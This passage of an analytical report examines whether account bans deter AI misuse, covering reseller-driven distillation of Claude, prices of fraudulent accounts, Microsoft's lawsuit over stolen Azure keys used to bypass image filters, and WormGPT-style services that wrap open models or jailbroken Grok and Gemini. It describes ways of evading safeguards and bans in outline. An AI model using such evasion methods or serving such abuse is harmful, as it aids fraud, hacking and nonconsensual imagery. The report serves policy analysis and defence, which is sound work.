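None of the three companies had responded publicly or to reporters when TechInformed published its article on the accusation. DeepSeek had also made no public comment on a similar claim by OpenAI (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, CNN, 2026). In July the Chinese government rejected a separate US government accusation that Moonshot had used Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, and insisted that China's AI companies had made their progress independently (*Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, The News International, 2026). Researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the US claim (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's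 Kimi K3*, 2026).

The critics' second premise requires only that somebody ran thousands of false accounts and replaced them when they were closed, so the dispute over who did the copying matters less here than it does to the companies. According to The Hacker News, Google also reported attempts to copy its Gemini model with more than 100,000 prompts. That report makes the general pattern more believable but doesn't confirm Anthropic's count of accounts.

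### How well replacement worked

The 16 million exchanges average about 667 for each of the 24,000 accounts, but the number per account varied a lot. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so its accounts must have averaged between 3,400 and 34,000 each. Resellers' accounts also carried other customers' requests, which the 16 million total leaves out.

Anthropic didn't say how many accounts it had closed, so 24,000 can't be read as the number of times somebody got around a ban. If the total includes the network of more than 20,000 accounts, most of the accounts were running at the same time. Spreading the work across many accounts makes each one look more like an ordinary customer, and some may never have needed replacing.

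*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, gives clearer evidence that closed accounts are replaced. It describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic closed them, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Having spare accounts made the switch fast, but somebody had to pay for them in advance.

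The September figures also show how much a single account could handle:

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies, February report | not stated | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 667 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
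| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 |

On its busiest day, Alibaba averaged more requests per account than the campaigns reported in February averaged over their entire duration. An account that sends 860 harmless-looking requests in a day could belong to any business with an automated service, so a developer has little reason to close it until something links it to the other accounts.

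The copying grew after February, although Anthropic had said then that it was strengthening its detection and sharing information with other AI companies. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi between March and July add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the campaigns might have been even larger without bans. But it is hard to argue from these figures that closing accounts kept the volume down.

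Closing accounts did make the companies easier to identify, because each had to coordinate so many accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. It matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and MiniMax's timing to its published product plans. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and saw nearly half its traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. An operator can replace an account in minutes, but changing how a whole organization pays, schedules its work and writes its code takes more effort.

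In response, Anthropic now tries to trace resellers' accounts to the organization behind them and act against all of that organization's accounts, instead of closing them one by one. It has also tightened checks on the programs that fraudsters most often exploited to open accounts, including its program for security researchers.

Replacing accounts on this scale took a paid reseller network, but someone with a smaller task can rent a share of one. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Anthropic misunderstood the resellers by treating them as tools that a few Chinese labs designed for copying. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes an open market that serves students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, who mostly want a better model than they can get at home. Some businesses sell accounts, others supply phone numbers or forward the requests, and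 almost nobody runs the whole chain. Anthropic can shut down one reseller, but the account sellers and customers remain for the next one.

The trade is not well hidden. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building were selling access to Claude and other US models, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of such businesses in China and reports that some resellers set up shell companies abroad to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon.

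Somebody who wants to jailbreak Claude can use the same resellers. Anthropic found one fraud operation in which a Chinese app studio used resellers' accounts to run more than 4,700 false personas on dating apps. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, so it does not seem to have needed a jailbreak.

But an account that stays open through 667 exchanges about coding might be banned within 20 about nerve agents, because a filter can catch a request for a nerve agent from its text alone, without comparing thousands of accounts. The distillation campaigns therefore show that people can get false accounts in bulk, but not how long an account would stay open if someone used it for jailbreak attempts.

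### What a new account costs

An abuser who has lost an account may need a new email address, phone number and payment card, and sometimes someone else's identity document. Researchers have studied the phone numbers most closely, because many websites text new users a code to check that they have a real phone.

In December 2025, researchers at Cambridge launched an index of the cost of getting past that check on more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 for a US number, $0.10 for a British one and $0.08 for a Russian one, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". Prices were much higher in Japan ($4.93) and Australia ($3.24), where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show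 photo identification.

These prices are for one step in opening an account, and the step can fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify false US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If buyers had to pay for every failed attempt, a $0.26 number that worked 21% of the time would still cost only about $1.24 per account. The university's announcement lists social networks, shops and apps, but no chatbot, so the index is only a rough guide to what an abuser of Claude or ChatGPT would pay.

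Earlier studies show what happens when a platform tries to make accounts harder to replace. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, a study of Twitter, researchers bought 121,027 false accounts from 27 sellers over ten months in 2012 and 2013. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, put the typical price at $40 per thousand. With Twitter's help, the researchers disabled 95% of the several million accounts they traced to these sellers.

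The effect was brief. Two weeks after Twitter began using the researchers' method, it was immediately suspending only 54% of the new accounts they bought, according to The Verge Today's *Researchers pose as scammers to cut back on twitter spam*. The researchers concluded that lasting disruption required a higher cost of registration and abuse checks at sign-up, according to Threatpost's *Researchers Put a Dent in the Twitter Underground* (2013).

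Google later tried raising that cost. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* reports on 4,695 Google accounts bought from sellers who had got them past the phone check, many with free internet phone numbers. These numbers were so easy to get that the market price of accounts had fallen by 30–40%. When Google blocked or restricted the numbers, the price returned to its earlier level. The sellers responded by changing suppliers. One phone company had provided about 80% of the numbers before the crackdown, but only 12% of those behind a new batch of 2,478 accounts bought afterwards. Google's measures made accounts more expensive, as a defender of bans would hope, but the sellers stayed in business.

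Claude accounts cost more because Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie in April 2026, and resellers began paying people abroad to supply them. Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* describes brokers recruiting students and villagers on Indonesian islands, sometimes through social media. One recruiter said each completed job paid about $3, which she split with the person who did it. In November 2026, online shops charged buyers between 65 yuan (about $10) and $20 for an identity check. An independent AI researcher whose accounts had been banned paid 1,250 yuan (about $190) for an account on Claude's expensive Max plan. He never managed to log in and was still waiting for a refund when Cheng wrote.

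The identity checks therefore raised the price of a replacement from cents to at least $10, although a seller warned buyers that Anthropic might close an account immediately after it passed the check. Prices in two other markets are similar or higher. *Account Farmers and Sellers*, by the security company DomainTools, describes a shop that listed ready-made accounts on 11 platforms at $2.10 to $40 each. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) reports a median asking price of $157 for established accounts, which come with followers and a history, but an abuser who will use an account only until it closes does not need a history.

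Even $190 does not deter everyone. The founder of a small Chinese image-generation company told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts, some of which he had opened himself, and that for a while he bought another each time. Twenty replacements at $190 would cost $3,800, about half a month's pay for the kind of programmer he compared Claude with. He is now considering spending the money on Google's Gemini instead, but mainly because a new version solved a problem that Claude could not.

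### The cost of scale

These prices make it possible to test the defenders' reply about cost and scale. Let *F* be the number of flags that an abuser's requests raise, *k* the number of flags that an account survives, and *a* the price of a replacement. The cost of the bans is

cost = (*F* / *k*) × *a*,

with *F* / *k* rounded down, because an abuser pays for a replacement only after losing an account. The abuser's $4 per attempt in the earlier example is roughly the case where *k* is 5 and *a* is $20.

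Suppose an operation raises 100,000 flags, each account is banned after 50, and a new account costs $10. The operation loses 2,000 accounts and pays $20,000 to replace them. Someone who needs only three flagged attempts to get one dangerous answer never loses an account and pays nothing for replacements. The flag figures are illustrative and the $10 is a round number, but the other prices below come from the markets just described.

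| What the operation has to replace | Price each | Cost for 100,000 flags | Cost for 3 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US phone verification | $0.26 | $520 | $0 |
| A cheap account | $10 | $20,000 | $0 |
| An identity check at the higher price | $20 | $40,000 | $0 |
| A Claude Max account | $190 | $380,000 | $0 |

Bans add a cost of *a* / *k* to each flagged request, which is $0.20 in the $10 example. That would stop a spammer who earns a cent from each message, but not a fraud ring that earns $5 from each successful request. Defenders are right that bans limit scale, but the limit affects high-volume abuse that earns little per request, which is rarely the most dangerous kind.

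The companies behind the distillation campaigns are an example of abusers who could bear the cost. At $10 each, 24,000 accounts would cost $240,000, or 1.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. Anthropic did not report what the companies paid, but a company building a flagship model could probably afford $240,000.

A developer can raise the rate by making *a* larger, as identity checks do, or by making *k* smaller, as connecting accounts to each other does. Suppose the developer notices that 100 accounts share a payment card and closes them all once they have raised a total of 500 flags. Accounts then last an average of five flags instead of 50, and the operation's cost rises from $20,000 to $200,000. The person with three flagged attempts still pays nothing, because they have no other accounts to connect.

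Lowering *k* for everyone, by closing accounts after two or three flags, would catch some people who want a single answer. But it would also close the accounts of novelists, nurses and security staff whose questions happen to look suspicious, and an abuser could buy another account for $10.

This tax is hard on researchers because careful testing takes many attempts. Suppose a researcher measures how often a jailbreak works by trying it on 500 harmful questions, three times each. If every attempt raises a flag, the account closes during the seventeenth question. An abuser making the same 1,500 attempts would need 30 accounts, at a cost of $300. The researcher could afford that too, but someone who intends to publish under a real name can hardly keep evading bans.

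Resellers further reduce what bans cost each abuser by spreading the loss among their customers. If a reseller with 10,000 customers loses 2,000 accounts at $10 each, the loss comes to $2 a customer, and most of those customers may never have tried a jailbreak. Chinese users can get Claude through resellers for as little as 10% of the official price, according to Qian, so an abuser who uses one may pay less than an honest subscriber. Using a reseller has other drawbacks, since logs of customers' requests may now be bought and sold. A reseller would also have some reason to drop a customer whose requests keep getting its accounts closed.

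Bans are most likely to work when an attacker has to search for a working method. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that automated attacks on classifiers can take hundreds of thousands of queries, and they expected a developer to ban standard accounts used in this way. But once someone finds and shares a method, others can copy it with very few queries. If a search costs $20,000 in lost accounts and 1,000 people use the result, the bans cost an average of $20 per person.

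One of the distillation campaigns included a search of this kind. Claude's internal reasoning is valuable for training other models, and Anthropic built safeguards to hide it, so an attempt to extract it is a jailbreak attempt in the sense used here. Anthropic reported that one company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. If every request had raised a flag and each account had lasted for 50 flags, the search would have used up 240 accounts, which would have cost $2,400.

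Better safeguards seem to have done more to change one company's plans. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards kept spoiling the results. Its employees turned to an older Claude model and another US company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. In a separate campaign, Zhipu had used 273 Claude accounts in ten days.

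## Stolen keys and a lawsuit: Microsoft against Storm-2139

Claude's resellers had to open or buy the accounts they used, but a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 allegedly used accounts belonging to other companies. Microsoft sued the group in December 2024. Nearly all public information about the group comes from Microsoft, and no court appears to have tested the allegations at trial.

The group targeted the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's business customers use OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Each request carries a customer's API key, and Microsoft charges that customer. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They built tools that let other people use the keys and get past the safeguards, then sold access with detailed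 instructions. The buyers made thousands of harmful images, often sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, described customer credentials "scraped from public websites" in his January 2025 post *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code published on such sites by mistake. Microsoft was more cautious in its complaint, which alleges systematic theft but concedes that the company does not know exactly how the defendants obtained every key.

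### The case so far

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was making prohibited images with customers' keys. The abuse continued until at least September 17, more than seven weeks after the first date in the complaint. It ended when Microsoft cancelled the keys and issued new ones. Masada writes that Microsoft revoked the group's access "upon discovery". Both accounts could be true if the group kept switching to other stolen keys, but Microsoft has not published a day-by-day record.

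Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on December 19, 2024, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and unsealed the case on January 10, 2025. On February 27, Microsoft filed an amended complaint, which describes six operators and seven users. It names four of the operators, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A fifth, in Austria, remains unnamed. Microsoft dropped its claims against the sixth, who lives in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but can sue that person again. Microsoft knows four of the users only by online names and the other three only as apparent residents of Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark.

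There is no sign that the case has produced a judgment. Law360's summary of *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists no outcome. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a history of its legal actions with entries up to June 2026, mentions no judgment, settlement or arrest in this case.

### Who pays for a stolen key

Unlike an abuser with throwaway accounts, a thief who loses a stolen key needs only another stolen key, and someone else pays for the images. Microsoft alleges that the group acted partly to avoid paying for the service. The defenders' reply that bans raise abusers' costs is weak here because it assumes that abusers pay for their own accounts.

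The group's requests instead used up credit its victims had bought and put their accounts at risk. Microsoft's customer agreement holds a customer responsible for any use by its "End Users" that breaks the agreement, although a customer could fairly object that a thief is not one of its users. When Azure's software flags repeated abuse, Microsoft employees may review the requests and email the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. If the abuse is severe or continues, Microsoft may suspend or terminate the customer's access.

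Each of those steps targets the company whose name is on the account. If Microsoft had closed the flagged accounts, it would have punished businesses that had done nothing worse than lose a key, and the group could have moved on to other victims. Microsoft reports that it replaced the keys, which locked out the thieves and let the customers carry on. But it could do this only after working out that somebody had stolen the keys.

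Detection was still valuable because the prohibited images led Microsoft to the theft, even though the flags pointed to the wrong people. A business account that suddenly starts producing sexual images of celebrities is fairly conspicuous. Making keys harder to steal is the most direct way to make replacement harder in a case like this. Microsoft advises customers to change their keys regularly, check code for keys before publishing it, and switch to a sign-in system that does not use keys. These precautions place almost no burden on a good-faith researcher.

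### What the terms of service added

The group's conduct broke Microsoft's terms, as the company pointed out in both of its posts about the case. The complaint also spends several pages on the customer agreement and the code of conduct. Yet none of its seven claims is for breach of contract:

| Claim | Conduct alleged |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering Azure's computers without authorization |
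| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | Getting round the controls on Microsoft's copyrighted software |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | Making and supplying tools for getting round those controls |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Producing harmful images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | Running a joint enterprise that committed fraud |
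| Trespass to chattels (Virginia law) | Using Microsoft's computers without permission |
| Tortious interference (Virginia law) | Draining funds that customers had paid Microsoft |

Microsoft's legal claims have hardly changed since it first sued. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* lists the same statutes and Virginia claims in the December complaint.

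A contract claim would have been awkward because the defendants got in with other people's keys and had apparently agreed to nothing. Only the last claim depends on contracts, the ones under which the victims bought their service. Microsoft also sued the three users in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, although it says they did not appear to make anything that broke its content rules. A clause about jailbreaks would not have helped against them.

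Microsoft also used copyright law against the group's evasion of its content filters, which is a separate act from using a stolen key. It argued that the defendants had reached parts of its software that the filters would have blocked. As an alternative to its actual losses, it asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, for a total of between $500,000 and $6.25 million on each of the two copyright claims. The argument about filters does not obviously depend on the stolen keys, so it also adds to the legal risk that researchers have asked companies to waive.

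The terms would have mattered more if the abusers had paid for their own accounts. Microsoft would then have had a much weaker case for fraud or unauthorized access, and breach of contract would have been one of its main complaints. Instead, the terms most clearly bound the customers whose keys the group had stolen. This is an extreme form of the asymmetry that critics describe, because the abusers had not accepted the rule that was supposed to deter them.

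### Why the court could reach the sellers

Storm-2139's operators needed some publicity to sell access to strangers. They had websites, public code repositories, servers and online names that their customers recognized, and Microsoft could find these too. None of the six lived in Virginia, but Microsoft argued that a court there could hear the case because two of the sites had .org and .net addresses, whose registries are based in the state, and because the group stored images on a computer there.

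Microsoft also used the lawsuit to find out who the operators were. Masada wrote that seizing the site would help Microsoft gather evidence about the people behind it and how they made money. News reports in January described three people running the service, and by late February the complaint described six. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reproduces an online discussion in which anonymous posters linked to a LinkedIn profile and joked that one operator had leaked his own first name on sites for programmers. Microsoft did not publicly name any of the seven users. A user who buys access and makes pictures at home needs no website and leaves much less to trace.

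This difference changes the earlier calculation. Suppose a seller has a one-in-100 chance of paying $500,000, the bottom of the range for one copyright claim. The expected loss is $5,000, far more than the $20 that the earlier example assigned to an abuser's account. If a buyer's chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $5. These probabilities are invented, but a lawsuit threatens the person who runs the service far more than any one customer.

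Those sums overstate the threat, because a Virginia judgment would be hard to collect in Iran, though probably easier in the United Kingdom. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive. Microsoft's staff and outside lawyers spent months on the investigation, and a company could hardly do that for each of several thousand accounts. A lawsuit might be worth the expense against a seller with many customers.

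In a later case, a federal court in New York ruled in May 2026 on a group that sold digital certificates, which verify the origin of software. The group had used shell companies and forged government identity documents to pass Microsoft's checks. According to internetcases' *Computer Crime*, the court noted that Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates without stopping the group, and treated this as a reason to let Microsoft seize the group's domain name. The case supports the critics' point about replacement, but it also gives defenders an example of what a company can do when bans fail.

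### Whether the lawsuit disrupted the group

Microsoft claims that the seizure disrupted the group's ability to run its service and had "a powerful deterrent impact among its members". In a later history, the company makes the stronger claim that it "severed the group's revenue streams". Neither page gives the group's revenue, or the number of customers or images before and after the seizure.

The dates also weaken the claim. Microsoft says that replacing the keys ended the abuse of Azure in September 2024, three months before the lawsuit. Another paragraph of the complaint alleges that the defendants continued the scheme until at least January 2025, but it still has the placeholder "DATE" where the day should be. If that paragraph is right, the seizure interrupted a working business. Otherwise it closed a site whose main product Microsoft had already cut off. The complaint also warns that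 the defendants would probably resume if they got more stolen keys. Microsoft had good reason to include this warning because it was asking for a permanent order, but the warning fits poorly with a claim to have shut the business down.

There is better evidence that the lawsuit frightened people. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' personal details, so the lawsuit did not frighten everyone. One of the group's code repositories is also no longer on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*. But the operators had offered their software to the public, and removing a repository does not delete any copies people have already downloaded.

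The emails are also the best hint that the trade continued after the seizure of one website. On January 11, 2025, the day after the court unsealed the case, somebody told Microsoft's lawyers that one of the operators was using and selling Azure access. Another message described a chat server and a website selling Azure keys, and a relay service with over 3,500 users. The senders were anonymous and may have wanted to ruin a rival, so this is weak evidence.

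Microsoft has reported firmer results in other cases. According to its history, action against Storm-1152, a Vietnamese business that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. After other cases, police in Nigeria made arrests and an Egyptian court imprisoned sellers of phishing kits. These are mostly the company's own summaries, but they include checkable outcomes, while the entry on Storm-2139 includes none. In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI "Hacking as a Service" Scheme*, Schneier called the lawsuit a positive move but was "not sure this will matter in the end", and nothing published since has settled the question.

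Nobody seems to have traced what the buyers did next. Some probably depended on the sellers, since the tools let people use stolen keys without writing code. Such a buyer loses more when a seller disappears than an abuser with a throwaway account loses in a ban. But Microsoft alleges that three of the operators ran versions of the software for other companies' AI services, including one for Google's cloud that used what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so a buyer cut off from Azure may not have needed a new seller. Counts of requests made with stolen keys at other providers before and after January 2025 would help show how many buyers moved, but no provider appears to have published them.

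## WormGPT and the move to open models

The critics' third premise is that an abuser stopped by a ban can switch to an open model. Since 2023, sellers on hacking forums have advertised chatbots without safeguards, and security researchers have identified the models behind several of them. Some ran on open models, as the critics would expect, but others were Grok or Gemini under a new name.

### The original WormGPT

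A 23-year-old Portuguese programmer announced WormGPT in March 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language site with a busy trade in cybercrime tools, and released it that June. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, traces it to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI published in 2021. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

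The programmer offered WormGPT as an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with "all sorts of illegal stuff". He told Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime, that roughly 200 people had paid for it. He also said it was no different from other uncensored models, or from a jailbroken ChatGPT, except for its larger dataset.

His customers wanted help with ransomware and phishing, and he began adding his own safeguards, which blocked requests about subjects including murder, kidnapping, ransomware and financial crime. He was still telling forum users that WormGPT would write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

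WormGPT closed on August 8, 2023, the day Krebs on Security named the programmer. According to Simonovich, the people behind it blamed the media exposure. As with Storm-2139, the sellers were vulnerable because they had to be visible to customers.

Critics can cite WormGPT as a case of displacement, but nobody reported whether its customers had lost ChatGPT accounts, or had ever had them. Some may have left because ChatGPT refused their requests. They would have left even without the prohibition and account closures, because ChatGPT would still have refused. A ban displaces only abusers who could otherwise have jailbroken the closed model and got what they wanted.

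### What later sellers offered

Other sellers soon adopted the WormGPT name. Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, tested two chatbots advertised as WormGPT on BreachForums, another hacking forum. He concluded with high confidence that one, from October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. The other, from February 2025, passed its customers' requests to Grok, along with hidden instructions meant to override Grok's safeguards.

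Simonovich relied on what the chatbots disclosed when he questioned them. A chatbot can be wrong about which model it is, but the older one's hidden instructions mentioned Mixtral by name, and the technical details it gave matched Mixtral's design. Those details are public, so another model could have recited them. The evidence that the other chatbot used Grok is a little weaker, since it consists of the chatbot's own answer and its leaked instructions. CyberScoop reported that sellers usually build such tools from open-source models, which would make the Grok variant an exception.

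The sellers of Xanthorox, a toolkit for malware and phishing, advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), it actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. Google closed all the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

Some sellers keep their base model secret. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined WormGPT 4, sold from September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for life. Its developers would neither confirm nor deny that they were jailbreaking somebody else's model. Unit 42 also tested KawaiiGPT, a free tool whose creator reported more than 500 registered users. He claimed to have built his own model, although one of his updates to users discussed running costs and mentioned Grok and Claude.

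New services continued to appear in 2026. In August, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the sellers of MessiahGPT promised help with ransomware, phishing kits and breaking into systems. *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (Antipov, 2026) put the price at eight dollars a month. In September, the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus on a hacking forum. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) described it as a substitute for jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude.

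The closest look inside one of these businesses comes from a study of the leaked source code of a service called WormGPT, by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) and Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reported its findings in December. The service ran on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and drew its answers from public articles about cybersecurity. Hidden instructions directed the model to act as an AI without limits. The advertised port scanner and self-altering viruses did not exist.

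| Service | Date | Price | Ran on | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original WormGPT | June 2023 | €60–100 a month | GPT-J (open) | about 200 paying |
| WormGPT variant | October 2024 | unknown | Mixtral (open) | about 7,500 in its Telegram channel |
| WormGPT variant | February 2025 | unknown | Grok (closed) | unknown |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | $50 a month | unknown | over 500 in its Telegram channel |
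| Xanthorox | exposed February 2026 | unknown | Gemini and other commercial products | unknown |
| MessiahGPT | August 2026 | $8 a month | unknown | unknown |
| WormGPT service with leaked code | study reported December 2026 | unknown | Mistral-7B (open) | about 200 paying, over 4,000 registered |

Known counts of paying customers are small. Vedomosti reports that in January 2026 the security company Group-IB knew of at least three sellers with more than 1,000 users. These figures are far below the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report, but they leave out people who download an open model and run it themselves.

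Most buyers are beginners, according to Oleg Skulkin of the security company BI.ZONE. A ready-made service saves them from having to jailbreak a commercial model or run one on their own hardware. Some may not know that they could download a similar model for free, another analyst told Vedomosti. The 200 people who paid for a repackaged Mistral-7B had switched to an open model, but not a good one. The earlier decision rule assumed that an abuser who leaves a closed model gets the best open one, so it overstates how well beginners do.

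A seller who depends on Grok or Gemini also has an account that the developer can close. Closing it cuts off all the seller's customers, at least until the seller finds another account or model. This favours bans, because a single closure can reach hundreds of people who never opened an account with the developer. But the seller can then move the whole business to an open model, and the customers may not notice.

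### Why criminals still want closed models

The people behind Xanthorox and the Grok variant could have used a free open model, but they chose one whose developer could cut off their access. The February report from Google Threat Intelligence Group gives the most likely reason, which is that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones such as Gemini. In May, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described state-backed groups and criminals who automated sign-ups and pooled accounts to keep their access to premium models. They would probably not go to that trouble if an open model served them as well. Even Zhipu, which makes open models, turned to other closed ones when Fable's safeguards frustrated it.

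Hardware is another reason. Many people who run models at home compress them to about half a byte per parameter. At that size, Mistral-7B's seven billion parameters take up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). Compressed the same way, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or nearly 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. The open models that come closest to Claude are therefore out of reach for most people working alone at home.

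An abuser can get around the hardware problem by renting machines or paying a company that hosts the model. But a hosting company also has accounts and payment records, and it can ban people. Whether it does depends on how closely it monitors its customers, and some hosts presumably do so much less closely than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Some abusers stay on closed models for convenience, even when they have little need for the extra capability. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, mentions a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT to help with romance scams, investment fraud and impersonating police. An open model could have written much of the text. But ChatGPT works on any phone, and the scammers may not have needed a jailbreak, because a request to translate a friendly message or polish a sales pitch looks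 harmless by itself.

RUSI says that closed models account for most of the documented criminal use so far. That is partly because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic investigate what people do on their own services, while nobody is in a position to report on a model running on a criminal's laptop. In one of the most serious cases of 2026, Google found criminals with a working exploit for a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, and it did not think the model was Gemini. It did not say which model they had used, so the model could have been open or closed.

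### How far behind open models are

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Positive Technologies and ITMO put it at five to 13 months, according to Kommersant. The gap in general ability may be smaller, since AKE Group reports that independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks.

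These gaps are between the best models of each kind. Someone paying for Mistral-7B in late 2026 was using a model first released in September 2023, so that person was about three years behind.

A lag of a few months matters a great deal for abuse that needs abilities open models don't have yet, and hardly at all for other abuse. If closed models gain a new hacking ability on January 1 and the lag is four to seven months, open models will have it between May 1 and August 1. Banning an abuser from closed models on March 1 would then delay them by two to five months, while banning them on September 1 would cause no delay.

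Open models have long been able to write usable phishing messages. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext asked WormGPT for a message to trick an employee into paying a false invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Readers of Krebs on Security were less impressed, and one thought the message had all the usual warning signs. But even a model from 2021 could write something usable, and open models have improved greatly since then. A developer that bans a phisher in 2026 may save itself some trouble, but the phisher can get nearly the same help from an open model.

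Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws is the opposite case, because the newest closed models are well ahead of open ones and a delay gives software makers time to find and repair the flaws first, using the same closed model. If nobody uses that time, the abuser does the same damage a few months later. According to The Decoder's summary of its findings, AISI warned that cyber defenders will have less time to prepare for new types of attack as the gap between open and closed models narrows.

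### When a ban buys time

An abuser will leave a closed model when replacing banned accounts costs more than the value the closed model adds over an open one. The next table compares the two amounts, using the earlier formula for the cost of bans and assuming that a bulk operation raises 10,000 flags and loses an account every 50 flags, or 200 accounts in total. The values added by the closed model are invented, and the account prices come from the market for Claude accounts.

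| What the abuser wants | Closed model adds | Accounts lost | Price of each | Cost of bans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing text in bulk | $1,000 | 200 | $10 | $2,000 | Switches to an open model, loses little |
| A new hacking ability, used in bulk | $30,000 | 200 | $10 | $2,000 | Stays and keeps buying accounts |
| The same, with dearer accounts | $30,000 | 200 | $190 | $38,000 | Switches and loses $30,000 |
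| One dangerous answer | $30,000 | 0 | $190 | $0 | Gets the answer |

The ban prevents much harm only in the third row. The phisher's victims are hardly better off after the switch. The abuser in the second row has a strong reason to evade the ban because the closed model is so much better. This is awkward for defenders because the abilities most worth withholding, those that only the newest models have, are also the ones abusers will do the most to regain.

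A ban therefore fails when abusers can switch to an open model that does the job nearly as well, as they already can for most fraud and phishing text. A ban can still delay abuse by a few months if closed models are well ahead, the abuser needs to make many requests that get flagged, and new accounts are expensive enough to cancel out the closed model's advantage. Someone whom Anthropic bans may be able to do the same job with Grok or Gemini, so the delay also depends on the most permissive of the leading closed models, as well as the best open one.

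Developers can influence the price of accounts, as the identity checks on Claude users show, but they have less control over open models. Google Threat Intelligence Group concedes that it has no direct way to prevent criminals from developing their own AI tools, and says it relies on threat intelligence instead.

### Researchers move too

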